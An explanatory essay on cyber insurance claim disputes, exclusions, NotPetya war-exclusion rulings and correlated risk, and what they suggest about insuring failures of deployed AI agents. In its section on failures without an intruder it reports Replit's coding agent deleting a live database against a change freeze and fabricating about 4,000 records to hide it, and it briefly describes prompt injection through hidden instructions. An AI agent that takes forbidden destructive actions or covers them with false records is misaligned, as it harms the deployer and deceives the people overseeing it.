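# What cyber insurance claim disputes predict about insuring failures of deployed AI agents

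## How insurance claims are made, disputed and decided

In an insurance contract, a business pays a premium and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses. Cyber insurance covers data breaches, ransomware (malicious software that locks a company's files until the company pays), network outages and the legal bills that follow. Insurers began selling it in the late 1990s and have argued with their customers ever since about what the policies cover. Those disputes now matter to businesses that use AI agents, because insurers are deciding how to treat agents and many of them see cyber insurance as a model.

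An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools with limited human direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives placing orders, moving funds and modifying software as examples. The lead author's company sells insurance for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the paper's claims about what insurance can achieve. The deployer is the business that uses an agent, not the vendor that supplies the model or product. When an agent goes wrong, the deployer will probably file a claim, which then follows a procedure that long predates computers.

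### The life of a claim

Suppose a wholesaler wants cover for its first year of letting an agent pay suppliers. On the application form, it answers questions about turnover, past losses and safeguards, such as whether staff log in with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) or whether a person approves large payments. The insurer can't see inside the wholesaler's systems, so it mostly has to trust the answers. Lord Mansfield described this problem in a 1766 English case, *Carter v Boehm*, observing that the facts on which an insurer judges a risk "lie most commonly in the knowledge of the insured only". (The insured, or policyholder, is the business that the policy covers.) The law still requires more candour from insurance applicants than from parties to most other contracts.

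A false answer on the application form is a misrepresentation, and it is material if the truth would have changed the insurer's decision to insure or the terms it offered. A material misrepresentation can lead to rescission, which cancels the policy from its start. The insurer then owes nothing on any claim, even one unrelated to the false answer. US states differ on whether an honest mistake is enough for rescission.

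The policy's insuring agreement describes the losses the insurer will pay for, and its exclusions remove kinds of loss that the agreement would otherwise cover. Its conditions set out what the insured has to do, such as reporting a loss promptly and cooperating with the investigation. The wholesaler pays the first part of any loss, called the retention, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit, with lower sublimits for some kinds of loss. Endorsements, which are extra documents at the back of the policy, can change any of these terms.

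Some policies also contain a warranty of controls, a promise that particular safeguards are in place or will stay in place. A misrepresentation concerns what was true on the day of the application, but a continuing warranty is easier to break because someone in IT can do it months later by switching off an approval step that slows everyone down. Insurers sometimes get the same effect with an exclusion for failing to maintain minimum security standards. The law firm Reed Smith's *Pressure points in cyber insurance policies revealed in litigation* warns that the broadest of these exclusions arguably let an insurer deny almost any data breach claim. The firm is writing for policyholders, but some of these exclusions use the phrase "industry standards", and it's hard to see which denials that would prevent.

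The loss begins when a supplier changes the layout of its invoices. The agent starts misreading the currency column, and for six weeks it overpays some suppliers and underpays others. Some of the overpaid suppliers won't return the money, which is a first-party loss (the insured's own). One of the underpaid suppliers stops deliveries and sues, which raises a possible third-party loss (the insured's liability to somebody else).

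The wholesaler has to notify the insurer, and claims already fail at this step. Many policies require the insured to discover and report a loss within the policy period. Reed Smith describes a technician who sees a glitch, fixes it and tells nobody, so the company realises only later what the glitch was. The insurer can then refuse to pay under the old policy because notice came late, and under the new one because the discovery came before it began. Agents may well make this worse. Trout and colleagues point out that agent failures are often silent, with the system looking healthy while it produces plausible but wrong output. The insurer may also decline to reimburse the wholesaler for lawyers and investigators hired without its prior written consent.

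Next an adjuster, the insurer's investigator, works out what happened and whether the policy covers it. For an agent, this means reading records of its instructions, the tools it used and the software versions it ran on, and comparing what the policyholder did with what it had said it would do. Trout and colleagues note that without such records, the adjuster has little beyond the policyholder's account. Sometimes the cause is outside the policyholder's systems, such as text on someone else's web page that misled the agent, and the page may have changed by the time anyone looks.

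While this goes on, the insurer will often send a reservation of rights, a letter warning that it may still deny some or all of the claim even though it is handling the claim as covered for now. An insurer that has reserved its rights may also try to recover money it has already paid. After a data breach at Cottage Health System, Columbia Casualty funded a $4.125 million settlement of the patients' lawsuit under a full reservation of rights. In 2015 it sued to get the money back, arguing that Cottage had failed to maintain the safeguards listed in its application.

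When someone sues the insured, many liability policies require the insurer to provide and pay for lawyers if the allegations could fall within the cover. This duty to defend is broader than the duty to pay a judgment, because it applies even if the case later fails or the damages turn out not to be covered. For a small deployer, the defence may be the most valuable part of the policy.

If the insurer denies the claim, the insured can sue for payment, or the insurer can ask a court to declare that it owes nothing. Travelers sought such a declaration in 2022 after a ransomware attack on a customer, International Control Services, alleging that the customer had misdescribed its use of multi-factor authentication. In the United States, the main check on insurers is the law of bad faith. An insurer that unreasonably denies or delays a claim commits a separate legal wrong and can owe damages well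 beyond the policy limit. One that turns down a reasonable chance to settle a suit against the insured within the limit may have to pay the whole judgment. An insurer that had a reasonable argument for denying the claim but lost in court usually owes little more than the claim. Many disputes settle privately before reaching court, so published rulings are a partial and probably unrepresentative record of how claims end.

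### Who has to prove what

In most US courts, the insured must show that its loss falls within the insuring agreement. The insurer must then show that an exclusion applies. If the exclusion contains an exception, the insured usually has to prove that the exception applies. To rescind the policy, the insurer must prove a misrepresentation.

These rules could decide many cases involving agents, because often nobody will be able to reconstruct what happened. An insurer relying on an exclusion for errors that originate in the vendor's underlying AI model, for example, has to show that the model was at fault and the deployer's own set-up wasn't, which might mean rerunning the same instructions on the bare model. Trout and colleagues consider such an exclusion effectively unenforceable unless the insurer has required the deployer to keep detailed logs. If instead the insured must prove that its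 agent malfunctioned in some defined way, missing logs weaken the insured's claim.

Courts also read unclear wording against the party that wrote it, a rule called *contra proferentem*. The insurer drafts the form, sells it to thousands of customers who mostly can't negotiate it, and could have written it more clearly. The rule gives it a reason to do so. Judges tend to read exclusions narrowly for the same reasons. However, a clause isn't ambiguous just because two parties disagree about it, and some courts are less generous to a large company whose broker helped write the wording. The rule has still mattered in expensive cases, including the rulings on war exclusions after the NotPetya malware attack of 2017. An insurer that loses this way can rewrite the clause, though, and the new wording applies once policies renew.

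### Failures without an intruder

A typical cyber claim begins with a break-in, and investigators look for the stolen password or unpatched server that allowed it. Many agent failures involve no break-in. Trout and colleagues divide agent failures into reliability failures, alignment failures (the agent pursues something other than what its developer or customer intended), security vulnerabilities, and failures that arise when many agents interact. Only the security vulnerabilities normally involve an attacker.

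Their example of an alignment failure is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database after being told to freeze all changes, then made up about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. Their example of a reliability failure is Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy that the airline then had to honour. The chatbot was barely an agent, since it only answered questions, and the airline had to pay just CAD 812. But neither case involved hacking, and in both the software acted within the access it had been given.

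An attack on an AI agent may not involve a break-in. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent reads and follows them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsettled whether this counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System", the kind of phrase on which cyber cover depends.

### Which policy might pay

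A business of any size holds several policies, and each has its own trigger, the event that brings the cover into play. Wordings vary a good deal, but the usual pattern is this:

| Policy | Usual trigger | An agent failure that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | An outsider claims for injury, damage to physical property, or certain other harms such as defamation | An agent publishes a false and damaging statement about a competitor |
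| Technology errors and omissions | A customer claims financial harm from the insured's faulty technology product or service | An agent inside a software service corrupts a customer's records |
| Cyber | A data breach or security failure; in some policies, also an outage with no attacker | An agent leaks personal data after reading planted instructions |
| Crime | Theft or fraud that takes the insured's money or property | A fraudster talks an agent into paying a false account |
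| Directors' and officers' liability | A claim that managers ran the company badly or misled investors | Shareholders sue over false statements about how closely people supervised the agents |

The wholesaler's overpayments don't fit neatly into any of these. Nobody was injured, no customer bought a faulty product, and there was no breach or theft. A cyber policy that covers system failures might pay for income lost while computers were down, but the wholesaler's computers stayed up throughout the overpayments.

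Other losses could fall under more than one policy. Leung and colleagues observe that the same AI loss can look like a cyber incident, a technology error, a professional mistake or a crime, depending on which cause in the chain one picks. They compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements, which show how insurers present their cover but not what they pay. In practice, cover may depend on how a policy defines a single term. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions advice to security chiefs to check how their cyber and technology policies define "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, a rogue agent's actions may fall outside the cover.

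### From silent cyber to silent AI

An older general liability policy that neither includes nor excludes AI may still cover an injury caused by an agent's mistake, which is known as silent cover. Silent cover can help the insured, particularly because courts often read unclear wording in the insured's favor, but the insurer has charged nothing for the risk and has a strong incentive to contest a large claim. Trout and colleagues, citing the insurance broker Aon, put more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents in silent cover as of March 2026. That figure is best read as "nearly all of it".

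Cyber risk began the same way. The first cyber policies of the late 1990s were narrow and had low limits, and for years most of the exposure fell under ordinary liability and property policies that didn't mention it. CSIS reports that the body that drafts standard US liability forms added exclusions for electronic data and cyber losses through the 2000s and 2010s, and that a specialist market developed to sell the coverage these exclusions removed. Large breaches between 2013 and 2017, including those at Target and Equifax, gave insurers enough loss data to set prices. Property insurance took longer. The Lloyd's of London market required property policies to include or exclude cyber explicitly only after NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in losses worldwide according to *Courting Disaster* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2021). The whole process took about twenty years.

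Insurance for AI seems to be following the same path, but faster. Optional exclusions for generative AI entered the standard US liability forms in January 2026, and a few specialist insurers already sell separate AI policies. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, likens the exclusions to the treatment of silent cyber. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* also describes the response to AI as more fragmented than the response to silent cyber. Some of that fragmentation seems to be between countries. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI cover into their policies while American ones concentrate on exclusions.

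The parallel between cyber and AI insurance is imperfect. CSIS argues that a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others running the same software, whereas a defect in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of deployers at once. This contrast seems overstated, since NotPetya did spread across companies worldwide. But three providers account for over 80 percent of AI deployments, according to figures used by Trout and colleagues, and this concentration gives insurers a motive for exclusions that has little to do with how careful any one deployer is.

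### Two predictions

People who study this history draw opposite lessons from it. The optimists expect insurance to reward safer deployment, because insurers lose money when their customers have accidents and so should look for safeguards that work and charge less to customers who adopt them. Trout, Dattani and Kvist make this case in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, and all three have ties to a company that sells AI insurance. Insurers have encouraged safeguards before. American malpractice insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for anaesthetists who adopted better monitoring practices, during a period when deaths under anaesthesia fell about tenfold. In cyber insurance, Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

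Sceptics expect the insured to end up bearing much of the risk. The best-known of them, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, build their case on cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). According to CSIS's summary of their research, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and enforced their requirements unevenly. Schwarcz and Wolff argue mainly that insurance did little to make anyone safer. Exclusions, low sublimits and rescission could also leave a deployer bearing the loss it most wanted to insure, even after years of paying premiums.

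The optimists are right about the mechanism if insurers charge careful deployers noticeably less and those deployers go on to have fewer or smaller losses. They are wrong about it if premiums mostly follow revenue and industry. Evidence on the sceptics' view includes the proportion of claims that insurers pay, how much of each loss the payment covers, and the wording of the new exclusions. An exclusion for ordinary agent mistakes returns that risk to the deployer before anyone files a claim.

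Evidence about safeguards will be the hardest to interpret, because insurers can use the same requirement to prevent losses or to deny claims. For example, the wholesaler states that a person approves large payments. An insurer that checks this before selling the policy, and gives a discount for it, gives the wholesaler a reason to keep doing it. Another insurer might accept the answer unread and examine it only after a loss, which Reed Smith calls "post-loss underwriting". If insurers deny claims over false answers about a safeguard that would have prevented the loss, that is at least compatible with the optimists' view. Denials over safeguards unrelated to the loss would be strong evidence for the sceptics.

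## What economic theory says about insurance and safety

A wholesaler that bears the cost of its AI agent's mistakes has a good reason to check the agent's work. That reason gets weaker if an insurer bears the cost, a problem economists call moral hazard. For example, the wholesaler might put off hiring someone to review large payments because the money at risk is no longer its own. Moral hazard needn't involve fraud or even conscious carelessness.

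Adverse selection is a separate problem that starts before anyone buys a policy. Suppose half the deployers in a market have a 2 percent chance each year of a $5 million loss, and the other half, which supervise their agents less carefully, have a 4 percent chance. On average, the careful deployers lose $100,000 a year and the others lose $200,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone about $150,000, plus its costs. Some careful deployers will go without cover at that price, so the remaining customers are riskier on average and the premium has to rise. CSIS traces the theory to work in the 1970s by George Akerlof, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz. The theory predicts that cover will shrink or disappear when insurers can't verify what customers know about their own risk.

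Risk-based pricing would deal with both adverse selection and moral hazard. If the insurer charged careful deployers $100,000 a year and careless ones $200,000, the careful ones would have no reason to leave and the careless ones could save $100,000 a year by improving. But the insurer has to be able to tell them apart, both when it sets the price and after the policy begins. A retention is a cruder incentive that works even when the insurer can't observe how careful the insured is, but only by leaving the insured with part of the loss.

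### Insurers as private regulators

Much of the economic literature treats insurance as a threat to safety. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that it can also make people safer, and that insurers sometimes regulate conduct better than governments do. An insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent losses can require its customers to adopt it, cut their premiums by more than the precaution costs them, and take business from its rivals. A firm knows which precautions it has taken but often has little idea how much each one reduces its risk. The insurer knows more about this and can convey it through the size of a premium discount.

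A shorter version of the article, written for the Cato Institute, gives the example of LoJack, a transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars. It deters thieves in general, so each one protects other people's cars too. Owners have little reason to pay to protect other people's cars, but an insurer that covers thousands of them does, and discounts of 20 percent are common. A deployer that reports a new fault in a popular AI model would similarly benefit others.

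Ben-Shahar and Logue also point to evidence that workers' compensation insurers made workplaces safer by tying premiums to each employer's past injuries, especially at larger firms. This method works only when losses are frequent. In the example above, even careless deployers go 25 years on average between losses, so an insurer can learn almost nothing from a clean record about how careful a deployer is.

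Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, divide insurers' work into seven activities: pricing, underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms), contract design, claims management, loss prevention services, research and education, and dealings with public regulators. They consider insurance prices unusually credible as safety advice, because insurers have an incentive to price accurately and learn from claims when they haven't.

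In the best-known reply, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that these tools are often weak. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) summarises the critics' examples, including insurers that underpriced risk to win market share and insurers that encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information. Cristian Trout is also the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* and works for the same seller of agent insurance, so he has no obvious reason to side with the critics.

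Competition explains much of insurers' weak incentive to improve safety. Trout (2024) points out in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that safety research also helps rival insurers that didn't pay for it, and that a customer can take one insurer's advice and buy another's policy. Strict requirements annoy customers, and giving advice can expose the insurer to lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and clients to press AI insurers for quick, unintrusive assessments, as they did with cyber insurers.

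The two sides also disagree about the right comparison. Much of what insurers do for safety only undoes the carelessness that insurance caused. Trout's 2025 article therefore reserves the term "net regulatory effect" for cases in which insurance leaves people more careful than they would be without it. This test is hard to pass for a deployer's own losses. An uninsured wholesaler would bear all of its overpayments, so it would already have the full incentive to prevent them. An insurer could make it more careful only by correcting a mistake or teaching it something. Insurance has more room to improve care when the harm falls on other people, particularly if the deployer couldn't afford to compensate them. Trout himself finds much less potential in small risks and product accidents, where market forces already reward care.

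Insurers can also cut their costs without making anyone safer, because denying a claim helps this year's profits as much as preventing it would. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurers shift losses back to their customers, or to the victims, instead of reducing them.

### What a safeguard is worth to the insured

Even so, denials could promote safety if policyholders with good safeguards were much more likely to get paid. A short formula shows when this works. Let p be the yearly chance of a loss, L the size of the loss, q the chance that the claim goes unpaid, and d the premium discount for having the safeguard. The number 0 means without the safeguard, and 1 means with it.

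Without the safeguard, the insured expects to bear p0·q0·L a year in unpaid losses. With it, the figure is p1·q1·L, and the premium is lower by d. So the yearly gain from adding the safeguard, before subtracting what it costs, is:

d + (p0·q0 − p1·q1)·L

This simplified illustration leaves out risk aversion, which is why firms pay more than their expected loss for insurance. It also leaves out retentions and the cost of disputing a denied claim.

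Suppose a loss would cost $5 million, and an approval step for large payments cuts its yearly chance from 4 percent to 2 percent. The step then prevents $100,000 of expected loss a year. The insurer's discount is only $5,000. The insured's gain depends heavily on which claims the insurer refuses:

| How the insurer treats claims | q0 | q1 | Yearly gain from the safeguard | Expected unpaid loss with the safeguard |
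|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays every claim | 0% | 0% | $5,000 | $0 |
| Leaves 10% unpaid regardless | 10% | 10% | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Leaves half unpaid regardless | 50% | 50% | $55,000 | $50,000 |
| Mostly refuses insureds without the safeguard | 50% | 5% | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Mostly refuses insureds that promised the safeguard | 10% | 30% | −$5,000 | $30,000 |

If the approval step costs $40,000 a year, it is well worth having, but in the first two rows the insured has no financial reason to pay for it. The insured does have a reason if the insurer refuses half of all claims, but it then bears half of its losses. A larger retention would have the same effect, and the insured would know in advance what it had to bear.

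The fourth row should interest supporters of private regulation. The firm's incentive is as strong as it would be without insurance, yet a firm with the safeguard still gets nearly all of its claims paid. In the last row, the safeguard comes with a warranty, and the insurer often finds that staff skipped the approval step. Adding the safeguard then halves the chance of a loss but leaves the firm $5,000 a year worse off. A well-advised firm might add the approval step but try to avoid promising the insurer that staff will follow it.

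If premiums fully followed risk, the discount would equal the entire reduction in the insurer's expected payments, and the insured would gain (p0 − p1)·L, or $100,000, whatever the values of q. Denials matter so much for safety because discounts are often small, as Schwarcz and Wolff report for cyber insurance.

The insured also has to know about the denials in advance. Suppose a firm in the fourth row lacks the safeguard and wrongly thinks its answers on the application form are good enough. It expects the insurer to pay every claim, so it sees a gain of $5,000 and doesn't add the safeguard. Its expected unpaid losses are actually $100,000 a year. Such overconfidence could be common. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses in six countries. More than 60 percent of those at medium-sized and large firms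 believed their existing policies covered risks from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Some of them may be right because of silent cover, but the belief is optimistic while insurers are adding exclusions.

In their Cato Institute article, Ben-Shahar and Logue defend the practice of checking an application only after a loss. They argue that verifying every answer beforehand is expensive, and that the threat of rescission keeps applicants honest at a fraction of the cost. They concede that an insurer might deliberately ask vague questions to trap applicants, and they rely on the courts and the law of bad faith to prevent this.

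This is a good argument about honesty, but an honest applicant can still be unsafe. An applicant that truthfully says it has no approval step, and gets cover anyway, doesn't risk rescission by going without one. Adding the step is worth little more to that firm than the premium discount. Truthful answers improve safety only if the insurer acts on them, such as by charging more or refusing cover. Claim denials promote safety when they are for missing safeguards that would reduce losses, and when the insured foresees the denials. Otherwise, they are at best an undisclosed retention, a share of losses that the insured must bear itself.

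### How insurable generative AI is

An insurer can reward safeguards only if it is willing to sell the policy. In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for whether private insurers can cover a risk. Five are actuarial: whether losses are random, how large the largest could be, how large the average is, how often losses happen, and how much more the insured knows than the insurer. Two concern the market: whether premiums are affordable yet sufficient, and whether the limits on offer are high enough. The last two are whether the insurance is legal and whether it fits public policy.

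*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the summary of the Geneva Association's study, applies the criteria to generative AI. The worst failures were on maximum possible loss, average loss amount and information asymmetry. CSIS at one point lists loss frequency in place of average loss, but the study rates frequency as a less serious problem because enough losses are likely in the medium term for insurers to learn from. The Geneva Association calls the grading "inherently subjective", and it covers generative AI in general, so it is a rough guide to any particular agent.

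The verdict on average loss looks least reliable for agents. CSIS supports it with a list that runs from Air Canada's CAD 812 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, and describes every item as the same failure, a system confidently generating false content. But Anthropic's settlement was about copyright, and the engineering firm Arup, also on the list, lost $25 million to criminals who used fake video of its executives. The losses vary so widely mostly because the term "generative AI" covers so many different things. Losses from agents that pay invoices should vary far less, and a deployer can limit the largest one by capping what the agent may spend.

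Information asymmetry is a more serious obstacle. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine writes in the Geneva Association's report that insurers can often judge cyber risk from public data, whereas AI is mostly used inside companies, where insurers can't see it. The insured may also change the system after the policy begins. Jia and colleagues see a hint of adverse selection in their survey, because firms that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered serious failures were more interested in insurance. People with more to lose usually want more insurance, which is harmless unless the insurer can't identify those firms and charge them accordingly.

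The report suggests audits of AI models, outside certification, reporting duties and limits on use. Agents could be easier to assess than human employees, because software can log everything an agent does. The insurer would still need the right to read the logs and would need someone who understands them.

### When a shared model fails

Maximum possible loss is a problem mainly because an insurer has many customers. An insurer might cover 1,000 careful deployers, each with a 2 percent yearly chance of a $5 million loss. If their losses are independent, it should expect about 20 losses a year, costing $100 million, and the number will nearly always fall between 10 and 30. If all 1,000 instead use the same AI model, and each loses $5 million only when that model fails, which has a 2 percent chance each year, the average cost is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 49 years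 out of 50 and owes $5 billion in the other.

Adding customers doesn't help, because each one increases what the insurer owes in the bad year. The insurer has to hold far more capital or buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) from companies that face the same problem. CSIS compares such a failure to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty security software update disabled computers at businesses around the world.

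Real losses will fall somewhere between the two cases. Deployers use the same model for different jobs, and a fault that ruins medical advice may not affect invoices. A spending cap or a human check also limits the damage when the model is at fault, so the losses are only partly outside the deployer's control. An insurer could reward such measures with a discount. But some of the premium would still pay for the capital the insurer holds in case of a bad year, and a single careful deployer could do little to reduce that part, except perhaps by choosing a less popular model.

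### Compulsory insurance and government backstops

Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it is too poor to pay for the harm it causes. A deployer with $2 million in assets has no more to lose from a $50 million lawsuit than from a $2 million one. It also has little reason to buy a large liability policy, since most of the cover would protect other people. An essay in Noema applies this point to AI developers, with the example of a system that kills a million people. Damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so any further harm would not affect its finances. The essay proposes punitive damages as a remedy.

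Compulsory insurance is another remedy. It makes the firm pay in advance, through the premium, for harm it could never pay for afterwards. It also counters adverse selection by preventing careful firms from dropping out. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance. Trout's 2024 paper proposes compulsory insurance for developers of the most advanced models, together with strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for catastrophes, up to a cap. He adds that the developers most likely to succeed may be those that most underestimate the danger, and that they would have to pay a premium based on someone else's estimate.

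Trout cites nuclear power as a precedent. Members of NEIL, an insurer that the utilities own jointly, must join an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, that body went to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Few cyber insurers could expect that much influence. Private regulation faces much smaller obstacles in nuclear power because the insurers have little competition and their customers can't easily leave, whereas a wholesaler buying cover for a payments agent is in an ordinary competitive market.

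In his 2025 article, Trout warns against a broad, shallow insurance requirement and prefers a narrow one that covers catastrophic risks at a few major developers. He would prefer a specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly. Either kind of requirement needs liability in place first, because a company that victims can't successfully sue has little reason to insure against their losses. The Institute for Law & AI's 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* argue that without liability, insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the costs of their risks.

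Compulsory insurance also requires willing sellers, and private insurers may not want to owe $5 billion in a single year. Governments have provided backstops for other risks. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created one for nuclear accidents and, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains, capped liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings drove reinsurers out of the terrorism market, and the United States created a terrorism backstop in 2002. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for correlated AI losses, but to introduce it in stages. It also admits that the nuclear model is narrow, built for about a hundred reactors at known sites under a single regulator. Far more businesses use AI agents, and no single agency inspects them.

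Like insurance itself, a government backstop can weaken firms' incentive to prevent losses. If they expect the government to cover the worst losses, they have less reason to prevent them, which Trout calls "charity hazard". Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, also questions why the public should underwrite a private technology whose benefits are less clearly public than those of vaccines or renewable energy. Charging for the backstop and requiring safeguards would partly address these concerns, provided that somebody checks the safeguards. The wholesaler's overpayments would be far too small to trigger the backstop, but it might still help the wholesaler indirectly. An insurer that no longer feared losses from the same fault at every customer would have one less reason to exclude ordinary agent mistakes.

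## Court rulings on exclusions and the reach of cyber cover

An exclusion for ordinary agent mistakes protects an insurer only if judges enforce it. Courts have been testing cyber exclusions for about ten years, often in lawsuits over older property and crime policies under which companies claimed losses from malware attacks and email fraud. There are fewer rulings on dedicated cyber policies. Halprin, Schwarz and Falokun (2025), in *3 New Cyberinsurance Rulings Aid in Policy Interpretation*, count only a handful of decisions on cyber wording and note that insurers share no standard form, so a ruling against one insurer may mean little for another's policy.

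| Dispute | Policy | Loss or sum in dispute | Who won on cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck v. Ace | Property | $1.4 billion | Insured, then a settlement |
| Mondelez v. Zurich | Property | Over $100 million | Nobody; settled |
| Apache v. Great American | Crime | $2.4 million | Insurer |
| Medidata v. Federal | Crime | $4.8 million | Insured |
| American Tooling v. Travelers | Crime | $834,000 | Insured |
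| SJ Computers v. Travelers | Crime | $600,000 | Insurer |
| P.F. Chang's v. Federal | Cyber | $1.9 million | Insurer, then a settlement |
| Gore v. Spinnaker | Cyber | $158,425 | Insurer |
| CiCi v. HSB | Cyber | $1.2 million | Insured, on the sublimit |
| Perry & Perry v. Cowbell | Cyber | $875,000 | Insurer |
| Southwest v. Liberty | Cyber | $10 million | Undecided, with the insured ahead |

Few disputes get as far as a ruling, so this tally can't show how often insurers pay.

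### NotPetya and "hostile or warlike action"

In June 2017 the NotPetya malware infected more than 40,000 computers at Merck, an American drug company. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), attackers had broken into the Ukrainian company that made the accounting software M.E. Doc and hidden the malware in its updates. Businesses used M.E. Doc to send tax data to Ukraine's government, and a Merck server in Ukraine checked for updates automatically. NotPetya spread to about 10,000 Merck machines within ninety seconds. It displayed a ransom demand but left the computers inoperable, disrupting manufacturing, research and sales. Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion.

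Merck claimed under 26 "all risks" property policies, which cover any physical loss or damage that they don't exclude. Together the policies provided $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible. They defined physical damage to include corrupted data and software, so the insurers could not easily argue that the malware had caused no physical damage. The insurers relied on an exclusion for loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded that the attackers were very likely working for Russia.

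The trial judge ruled for Merck, in January 2022 by most accounts but on 6 December 2021 according to the appeal court. The judge noted that both sides knew cyberattacks, including attacks by governments, had become common, yet the insurers had left the exclusion almost unchanged for years, so Merck could expect it to apply only to traditional warfare.

By the time of the appeal, many of the insurers had settled, and eight were still contesting $699,475,000 of cover. These eight conceded that "warlike" might not fit, but argued that "hostile" describes any government action that shows ill will. In May 2023 the appeal court rejected this argument and held that the exclusion requires military action. In the older cases it surveyed, an insurer had won when a milk plant near Saigon burned down after a military flare drifted onto it, but insurers had lost over an airliner destroyed by hijackers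 and a Beirut hotel damaged in factional fighting. Neither New Jersey court decided whether Russia was responsible for NotPetya, because under their reading of the exclusion it didn't matter.

*What is Hostile or Warlike?*, by Kennedys, a law firm that acts for insurers, calls the trial ruling wrong, partly because the exclusion doesn't contain the word "traditional" and partly because the judge relied on cases from before the internet. According to *Merck, insurers settle case over losses from 2017's NotPetya cyberattack* (Ayers, 2024), the insurers' trade association argued more broadly that if insurers must name every new method of attack, many exclusions written to last will become useless. This worry is reasonable, and a destructive attack by one state on another is a fairly natural example of hostile action. But the insurers had the burden of proof, and they could have added a sentence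 about cyberattacks at any renewal.

The New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the Merck case on 4 January 2024, but the parties settled just beforehand on confidential terms, six and a half years after the attack. Mondelez, a food company with a NotPetya claim of more than $100 million under its own property policy, had settled its dispute with Zurich over a similar exclusion in October 2022. That leaves the two Merck rulings as the only case law. Simpson Thacher's *New Jersey Appellate Court Affirms That War Exclusion Does Not Bar Coverage* (2023) notes that the court refused to define which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover, so another victim of a state attack could still lose on different facts.

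### The Lloyd's rewrite

Insurers began rewriting the exclusion before they lost to Merck in court. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion Clauses* (2021) introduced four model clauses on 25 November 2021, eleven days before the New Jersey trial judge's order. The clauses responded to a requirement that Lloyd's had issued in July 2020, and they were for dedicated cyber policies, whereas Merck's were property policies. PropertyCasualty360's *Lloyd's of London to exclude state-backed cyber attacks from coverage* (2022) presents the change roughly as a response to the Merck loss, which doesn't quite fit these dates. The insurers were reacting to NotPetya itself, and perhaps to the risk of losing in court.

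The ruling may have mattered more for the exclusions that followed. In May 2022, Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration* found that take-up of the clauses was still tentative. Lloyd's then required dedicated cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks. According to Insurance Times' *Managing agents must show that exclusion clauses have been legally reviewed*, it did so because such attacks can spread and so create "a systemic risk to insurers". Insurers have the same motive to exclude failures of widely used AI models.

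The new clauses replace "hostile or warlike action" with "cyber operation". K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) explains that the term covers attacks that a state carries out or sponsors to block, alter or destroy information on computers that are in another country or belong to that country's government. The attack need not involve military action. The strictest of the four clauses excludes all loss from such operations. The other three are narrower, according to Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023). They exclude, for example, operations that seriously disrupt a state's essential services or security, but they cover some lesser operations, though one version does so only up to a sublimit. The most generous version also restores cover for affected computers outside the disrupted state. A company in Merck's position might keep a good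 deal of its cover under that version but lose nearly all of it under the strictest.

All four clauses require somebody to decide whether a state was behind the attack, a question the Merck courts could leave open. In the 2021 wording of *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, the "primary but not exclusive factor" in that decision is whether the government of the country where the affected computers are blames another state. The insurer still has to prove that the exclusion applies. But a government's decision to blame another state is diplomatic, and it may take months or never come. The United States publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. PropertyCasualty360 asks what cover the insured has in the meantime.

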